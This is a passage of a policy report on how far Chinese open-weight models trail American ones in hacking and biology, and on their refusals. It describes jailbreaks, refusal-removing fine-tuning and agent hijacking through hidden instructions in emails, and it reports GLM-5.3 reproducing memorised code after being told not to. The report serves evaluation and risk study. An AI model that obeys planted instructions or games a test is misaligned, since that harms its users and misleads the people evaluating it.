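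CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters off, because refusals would have hidden some of their ability. This makes the comparison of ability fair, but the public versions have their filters on, so a criminal who wanted help with an exploit in June 2026 may not have been able to get all the help Opus 4.6 could give. The release of GLM-5.2 may therefore have helped attackers more than a four-month lag suggests.

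### The UK comparison and "The Last Ones"

UK AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on the same day as CAISI's report. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacking websites. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight typically required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

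In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI got the same result for GLM-5.2, including the model it matched. Since UK AISI used its own tasks, this agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI exaggerated the American lead, at least for this model.

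Each short task tests a single skill. To test whether a model could combine those skills in one long attack, UK AISI used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, ending with data theft. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps.

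GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was released. UK AISI's headline estimate is that the two Chinese models trail by four to seven months, but V4 Pro's lag on this range must have been longer.

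The headline gap was still narrower than the six to ten months UK AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI gives more weight to the short tasks than to the ranges because it has many more short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

The lag may be slightly shorter than these tests suggest, because UK AISI did not tune its setup to get the best out of the Chinese models, and a determined attacker would. The Chinese models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the same comparison between V4 Pro and Opus 4.5, V4 Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with V4 Pro, which makes up for some of its weakness.

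### Kimi K3's one success in ten

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the US and UK governments tested it together before the weights came out. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

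K3 could make progress on many of the 41 flaws, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning full control of the target. The best American models achieved it on 20 flaws on average.

The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, while CAISI's own report gives 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9. The testers do not explain the difference. It is probably too large to be due to chance, so they may have changed the setup. A difference of two or three points between scores from separate reports is therefore weak evidence of a difference between models.

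The joint assessment also estimates K3's position on CAISI's hacking scale, but it uses only ExploitBench, while the other models' positions come from several benchmarks. K3's position is therefore less certain and mainly reflects skill at writing browser exploits.

K3 did better on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3 had done less than half the work even though step 17 is just over halfway by count.

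K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15. Four closed models had completed the range before, and the best two had done so in six and seven runs out of ten.

A single success in ten runs is weak evidence about how often K3 would succeed. The usual 95% confidence interval contains every success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate p at which one or more successes in ten runs would happen only 2.5% of the time:

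1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.25%

Its upper end is the rate at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 44.5%

K3's true success rate on this range could thus be anywhere from one in 400 to nearly one in two, but it is probably lower than the best closed model's. If the two were equally good, a gap as wide as one success against seven would occur only about 2% of the time. For the model with six successes, the chance is about 6%, so the completed runs alone are not enough to show that K3 was worse than that model. The difference in average steps is stronger evidence that K3 was behind.

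An attacker can try more than once, so the table gives the chance of at least one success over repeated runs, assuming the runs are independent.

| Success rate per run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (lower end) | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 10% (observed) | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 44.5% (upper end) | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Cost would do little to limit the number of attempts. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 20 would cost $920. It did not publish a figure for K3.

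The independence assumption is more doubtful. All ten runs were on the same network, so the interval covers only random variation between runs, not differences between companies' networks. K3 might succeed often against some networks and never against others. In that case, an attacker who tried a hundred different companies would still find some victims, even though a hundred attempts on one of the resistant networks would all fail.

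"The Last Ones" is also easier than a well-defended network. Nobody is watching for intruders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure a route to the end exists. The testers concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once given a target and a way in.

That is close to what the Beijing line on cyberattacks forbids. Whether K3 crosses it depends on whether an attack still counts as autonomous when a person supplies the initial access, and on how large the loss must be. The theft of a small company's data could easily ruin it. On a strict reading, K3 crossed the line in July 2026, but if the line is meant for attacks on banks or power grids, the test came nowhere near showing that K3 crossed it.

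Tests by Irregular, an AI security research company, broadly agree with the governments' results. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, the company's set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some scenarios in early 2026, but GLM-5.2 solved none. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on shorter, self-contained tasks.

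K3 then became the first open-weight model with a confirmed success on the scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular also asked K3 to do open-ended research on flaws in real software, and K3 made progress but completed none of the tasks. Irregular concluded that K3 lagged more in the reliability needed for long operations than in security knowledge.

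### GLM-5.3 and the tests since

When UK AISI published its comparison in July, it warned that the results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 soon provided some evidence that they would. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the model in August but held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

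CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

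GLM-5.3 came even closer to the closed models in Anthropic's tests, producing a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to build complete exploits autonomously has now spread beyond the developers who restrict it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But CAISI and the Japanese institute also found that GLM-5.3 was well ahead of earlier open-weight models.

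Irregular's figures show a wider gap on longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers told it not to. A model that remembers a published solution can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. This is a particular concern for public benchmarks built on known flaws, such as ExploitBench. It casts less doubt on the three completed attacks because, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the violations occurred in separate evaluations.

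Closed models have kept improving too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range UK AISI has built.

Neither government appears to have published a test of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's announcement that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability. Without a government test, there is no official check on whether the reduction worked or how easily further training could reverse it.

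### How far behind Chinese models are in hacking

The table lists the estimates of the lag. The figure for CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the time between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2.

| Tester | Model | What the estimate covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
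| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is two or three months longer than CAISI's for the same model. The two organisations combine different benchmarks, and both choices are defensible, so a range of four to seven months is a fairer summary than a single figure.

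Where UK AISI tested the same model on both short tasks and a full attack, the lag was longer on the full attack. The Beijing line concerns full attacks, so the longer estimate is more relevant, even though fewer tests support it.

UK AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model. If the lag is four months, a hospital or water company that takes six months to update its systems will still be exposed when that model is released.

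A model can be seven months behind and still be able to carry out a damaging attack, so the lag does not show whether it has crossed the red line. If the lag stays constant, open-weight models will cross the line a few months after closed models did.

### Refusals

In its September 2025 tests, CAISI also found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

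GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with clearly malicious or unauthorised purposes. It complied with only a low percentage of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

Yet GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 turns. The tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and security researchers do similar work for legitimate reasons. The model had learned to refuse requests that sound criminal, but this did not stop it from building exploits.

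K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's short tasks, but this barely affected the testing. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

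These comparisons reflect how the models are released as well as the models themselves. For the refusal tests, CAISI left the American models' external filters on, as the public would encounter them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. GLM-5.2 might refuse more requests on Z.ai's own service, but that would not help much because an attacker can use a downloaded copy.

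CAISI did not test any Chinese model after someone had altered its weights to remove refusals. It therefore describes its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2's improvement over R1-0528 protects mainly against misuse of the model as published.

CAISI also tests for agent hijacking, in which a third party hides malicious instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. In 2025 simulations, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. Some of the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. In 2026, CAISI tried 31 public attacks against GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Agent hijacking endangers the people who use the models, and the Beijing red lines do not cover it.

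### Biology

The governments have published much less about Chinese models and biological weapons. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models, both with and without a jailbreak, and gave more detailed answers. It complied less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

CAISI says this benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". The testers measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer, so an answer full of technical terms would score highly even if following it would ruin the experiment. This could realistically happen, since models often gave wrong technical details in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The benchmark shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer than American models, but it does not measure uplift.

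CAISI's science benchmarks measure accuracy on harmless questions. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On the olympiad problems in FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. These gaps are much smaller than the one on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Chinese models may therefore be closer to American ones in scientific knowledge than in hacking. But exam questions are a poor guide to whether a model can help someone design a weapon, and all the leading models now score so highly on GPQA-Diamond that it barely distinguishes them.

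UK AISI tests biological and chemical ability directly. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These results are for the leading models as a group, with no separate scores for Chinese models.

The same report cites outside estimates that UK AISI summarises as a general gap of four to eight months between open and closed models. On that basis, one might expect the best Chinese models to reach the same level within a year of the closed models, if they have not already. This assumes that general ability is a good guide to ability in biology, which may not hold if a developer filtered its training data. UK AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its comparison of hacking ability.

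## Biological and chemical tests by laboratories and independent researchers

Most of the evidence on Chinese models and biological weapons comes from American AI companies and academic groups. The companies have an interest in the results. Anthropic has cited its results while arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. OpenAI and Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, have cited comparisons with Chinese models to justify publishing their own weights.

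### Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known claim on 5 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek published R1. He said in an interview carried by Lawfare that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model in Anthropic's bioweapons tests (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider, 2025). These tests check whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily get from textbooks.

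According to the transcript on ChinaTalk, Amodei complained that the model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information, so his claim is mainly about refusals. He did not give the model's version, the number of questions, any scores, or the results for other companies' models, so nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim.

He also said he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", but that they might be later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously. Much of the interview was about export controls, and some Chinese commentators suspected a commercial or political motive. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* quotes one who accepted that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it to defend American dominance.

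Anthropic released some figures seven months later, when its co-founder Jack Clark answered written questions from a US House committee. Clark (2025) wrote in *Questions for the Record* that the company had asked R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four, while one Claude 4 model refused 13 and another refused 12.

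R1-0528 answered 83% of the questions, and the Claude models answered 46% and 50%. The difference is large, but R1-0528 did not answer every question and the Claude models did not reliably refuse. Clark did not report how accurate or useful any of the answers were.

He did report that R1-0528 was no better than the original R1 in Anthropic's biology tests, and that neither had abilities that would create "materially new national security risks". So Anthropic's position in September 2025 was that DeepSeek's models were too willing to help, although they could not yet provide much help.

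### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI faced the same problem in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Other developers had assessed their open-weight models by measuring how often the published version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore trained gpt-oss further so that it stopped refusing and became as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

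They imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They kept the altered weights private.

On one set of written questions about biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered gpt-oss with three Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

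| Test | What it measures | The altered gpt-oss beside the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Spotting errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| Free response | Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Clearly ahead of all three |

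*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that the leading open and closed models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on tacit knowledge. On ProtocolQA, however, gpt-oss fell short of strong experts even after the extra training.

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points above R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it tested neither.

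The comparison was uneven because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. This exaggerates gpt-oss's lead and makes OpenAI's release look riskier than a fair comparison would. It also makes the Chinese models look safer than they are, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could train R1-0528 or Kimi K2 in the same way, and the study did not measure how well those models would then perform.

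OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the results informed the decision to publish. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which it would give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's internal safety group concluded that they could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

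Chinese releases thus helped justify an American one, gpt-oss, which then became part of the baseline for the next developer. Because such small increases in risk add up, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

The study also has a discouraging result for data filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general capabilities and no such reduction. The UK-backed research that found filtering effective had removed hazardous material rather than reducing biology text as a whole. A developer that relies on filtering probably has to remove nearly all of the relevant material.

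### Scores on expert virology and chemistry tests

The newest broad comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026. Reflection AI tested Beam, its first open-weight model, and 12 other models. Eight of those were Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table gives the best score by a Chinese model on each knowledge test.

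| Test | Subject | Human reference | Best Chinese model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | GLM-5.2 | 60.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3 | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Difficult research problems | 14% | Kimi K3 | 47.9% |
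| WMDP-Chem | Chemistry relevant to weapons | None given | GLM-5.3 | 78.2% |

The human figures come from specialists, who answered most of the biology questions within their own fields. They could use any resource except AI and colleagues. Zhang et al. report that the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question. An expert with a week and a laboratory team would presumably do better.

Scores on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability r, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is r⁶:

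- For GLM-5.2's 56.4% in virology, r is about 91%.
- For the experts' 21.1%, r is about 77%.

The model did outperform the experts, but a score nearly three times as high does not mean three times as much knowledge.

The Chinese models do not stand out from other open-weight models on these tests. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, slightly more than GLM-5.2, and all 13 models scored above the human reference. The models rank differently on biology than on hacking, so a model's hacking results are a poor guide to its biology results. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when CAISI tested it in September, but it scored 37.5% on World-Class Biology, ten points below Kimi K3.

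Reflection AI tested no closed models, so it is hard to estimate how far the Chinese models trail them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives virology scores of about 35% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and about 42% for a Claude model released in 2026. GLM-5.2's 56.4% is higher than both, but Reflection AI used a July 2026 version of the test and left out the questions with images, so the scores may not be comparable.

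The evidence on chemistry is thinner. WMDP-Chem has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored between 77% and 78.2%, above Beam's 62.4%. The test leaves out anything too sensitive to publish and covers related background knowledge instead. Its questions are public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

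Reflection AI also ran two tests in which models used software tools to work through biological design problems. On one, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every completed attempt. On the other, which was more closely connected to misuse, Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. Each test had only ten problems, and nobody checked the designs in a laboratory.

### How often the models refuse

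Reflection AI measured refusals with 398 high-risk biology requests. Beam refused 64.6% of them and OpenAI's gpt-oss refused 61.3%, but no Chinese model refused more than 35.9%. Two non-Chinese models, Inkling 1T and Nemotron 3 Ultra, did no better, which suggests that low refusal rates are common among open-weight models generally.

The test also included 144 harmless requests. Beam answered 97.2% of these, and the other models each answered at least 97.7%. A developer can therefore make a model much more cautious about dangerous biology without making it noticeably worse for ordinary scientists, at least when users leave the safeguards in place.

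The result fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. But Reflection AI was promoting Beam as a safer alternative, and using two of the tested models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, as graders weakens its method. They and a third AI model decided by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal, counting an answer as compliance even if it was wrong or incomplete.

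### From exam scores to what people can do

These scores are only indirect evidence about the Beijing weapons line, which concerns what people can do with a model. Even with a high-scoring model, a user may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a model's knowledge reaches the user by giving people the same kinds of questions used to test models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% on its own, while novices who could consult several leading models scored 25.3%.

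Their results also suggest that current Chinese models could help at least as much as those in the study. With AI, the novices' virology score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and their score on dangerous pathogens rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. They mostly used closed American models from the first half of 2025, which averaged 41.1% on the pathogen test on their own. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 now score about 60%. The questions have changed somewhat since, but it would be surprising if a novice got less help from Kimi K3 in 2026 than from OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

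*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that models already provide a great deal of information and substantial help with design, but that evidence that they help people complete the whole process is weak and inconsistent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Most trials recruit novices, so they may miss the people AI helps most.

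### Trials with novices

Before 2025, trials had found little benefit from using AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without AI.

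*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial since then. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write hypothetical attack plans, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only a search engine. The table compares this study with three others.

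| Trial | People | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | Mainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plans for four types of weapon | One unnamed model | Clear uplift only for radiological weapons |
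| Reflection AI | 20 | A written plan for making a dangerous virus | Beam or Kimi K3 | Average score of 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

Only Reflection AI's trial is known to have used a Chinese model. Its participants, who had no scientific education, had five hours to write a plan using only the model Reflection AI assigned them. Experts then scored the plans.

Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift.

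The trial cannot support that conclusion. It had no group working with the internet alone, so it could measure only the difference between two models, not uplift. It was also very small, so if one person in ten gets a high score, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 44.5%. The high score may have been a fluke. But if one untrained person in 20 could write a workable plan in an afternoon, that would matter far more than a median score of zero.

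The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence on physical tasks because it had a proper control group and real laboratory work. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success, but it probably did not triple it. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

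The headline figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose slightly less, about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

AI made no clear difference in one of the study's eight problem sets, a long virology exercise on which participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Both groups had received the key research paper beforehand, so much of AI's value to a beginner may lie in finding and explaining the right source. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

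These trials provide little evidence about Chinese models. The well-designed ones mostly used closed American models, often from mid-2025, and the one that used Kimi K3 had only ten people in each group. For now, the case that Chinese models help people with weapons design depends on reasoning from test scores and from trials of other models.

### Deciding when uplift is large enough

Even a perfect trial would not show whether a model has crossed the Beijing line, because the signatories never said how large an increase counts as "substantial". Gupta and colleagues propose a rule for deciding this.

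They divide participants into three groups. The first writes a plan without the model and then revises it with the model's help, the second never uses the model, and the third uses it throughout. Comparing the groups shows how much the model helps someone start from nothing and how much it improves an existing plan.

Experts who do not know which plans had AI help then rate them on measures such as accuracy, completeness and the likelihood of success. For the uplift to count as material, at least one measure must meet both of these conditions in both comparisons:

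- **Size.** The average rises by at least 10% of the scale's range. That means 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100%, or 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10.
- **Significance.** The rise is unlikely to be chance at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of measures. With 20 measures, for example, each result would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025.

Without the correction, a study with 20 unrelated measures would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect (1 − 0.95²⁰).

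In the trial, only radiological weapons met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold. An open-weight developer would have to make any such training changes before publication and could not rely on the filters.

The trial also shows that expert-quality answers are not the same as uplift. Experts rated the instructions in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological plans as expert-level or better, but neither field met the standard. This may be because people with a search engine could find comparable instructions.

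Among the other trials, the rise of about 12 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' study would meet the size condition, but the laboratory trial would not, because slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. The trials tested different tasks, so the choice of task can matter more than the choice of threshold.

The 10% threshold, like any margin in percentage points, works badly for rare events. Experts put the average chance that a biological plan written with the model would cause mass casualties as low as 2.6%. On that estimate, the model could not have raised the chance by 10 points even if plans written without it had no chance of causing mass casualties. The threshold is therefore least sensitive to mass casualties, the most important outcome, though other measures, such as accuracy, could still have triggered it.

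Anthropic has looked at ratios instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols in the company's trials. Anthropic treated its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons as crossed because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Ratios suit rare events better, but they can make a trivial change look alarming.

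Both approaches rely on averages, which can hide large gains by a few people. A rule for open-weight models might also need to count the participants who pass a level experts consider dangerous, since only a few people need to succeed.

A result below a threshold is also weaker evidence of safety than a result above it is of danger. Zhang's Tsinghua project quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This makes it hard for developers to meet the burden of proof the Beijing signatories set.

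The project also records that in early 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. If Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months in biology, as they do in general ability, the same doubt would apply to the models Chinese companies released in the second half of 2026.

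## What Chinese developers test and change before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it and still retrain it or withhold the weights. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to show at this stage that a model does not cross the red lines. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have published little evidence of this. Most of their safety results measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, not what it could help someone do if they got past the refusals.

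Moonshot departed from this pattern in October 2026, when it published figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to attack software, with and without a measure meant to reduce that ability.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

DeepSeek's fullest safety disclosure accompanies *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1's weights. The company added safety details in response to reviewers' comments.

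The researchers ran R1 on six public safety tests and on 1,120 questions of their own, which covered 28 kinds of harm in Chinese and English. They also tried more than 2,000 jailbreak prompts. They rated R1's safety without a filter as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating improved when they added the filter that DeepSeek uses in its online service. This filter checks for risky keywords and sends suspicious conversations to a second model for review.

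The lower rating applies to downloaded copies. Guo and colleagues advise anyone who hosts the model to add a similar filter, and they acknowledge that further training could weaken its built-in protections. They also warn that R1's reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable if a jailbreak succeeds. But they tested only whether R1 would answer, not how much it could help with a weapon or whether it could carry out a cyberattack.

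In 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for offensive hacking and self-replication, two of the dangers in the Beijing red lines. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether any test has ever delayed a release. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, from December 2025, focuses on efficiency, reasoning and agent tasks and includes no weapons or hacking evaluation.

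Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) likewise gives results for mathematics, coding and many languages but none for dangerous abilities. A few months later Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, a set of small models that classify requests and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. The unsafe categories include instructions for making weapons and hacking. Companies that host Qwen can use Qwen3Guard as an outside filter.

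Z.ai published even less about GLM-5.2. CAISI compared the company's claims with its own test results and found that Z.ai had reported nothing on hacking, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai did report coding results, and placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but the public had no measurement of that ability until the US government provided one a month after the release.

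Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of its weights for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI describes how a developer should test an open-weight model against yellow and red lines. Published results from such tests would show whether Z.ai follows the framework.

### Moonshot's tests of refusals

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes automated red-teaming on topics such as chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. The tests used only a few prompts for each topic and method of attack, so they could reveal obvious gaps but not measure precisely how often the model complied with harmful requests.

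Testers at the security firm Mindgard have since got past the refusals of Kimi models, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 article based on BBC reporting. Moonshot began an internal review. It told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

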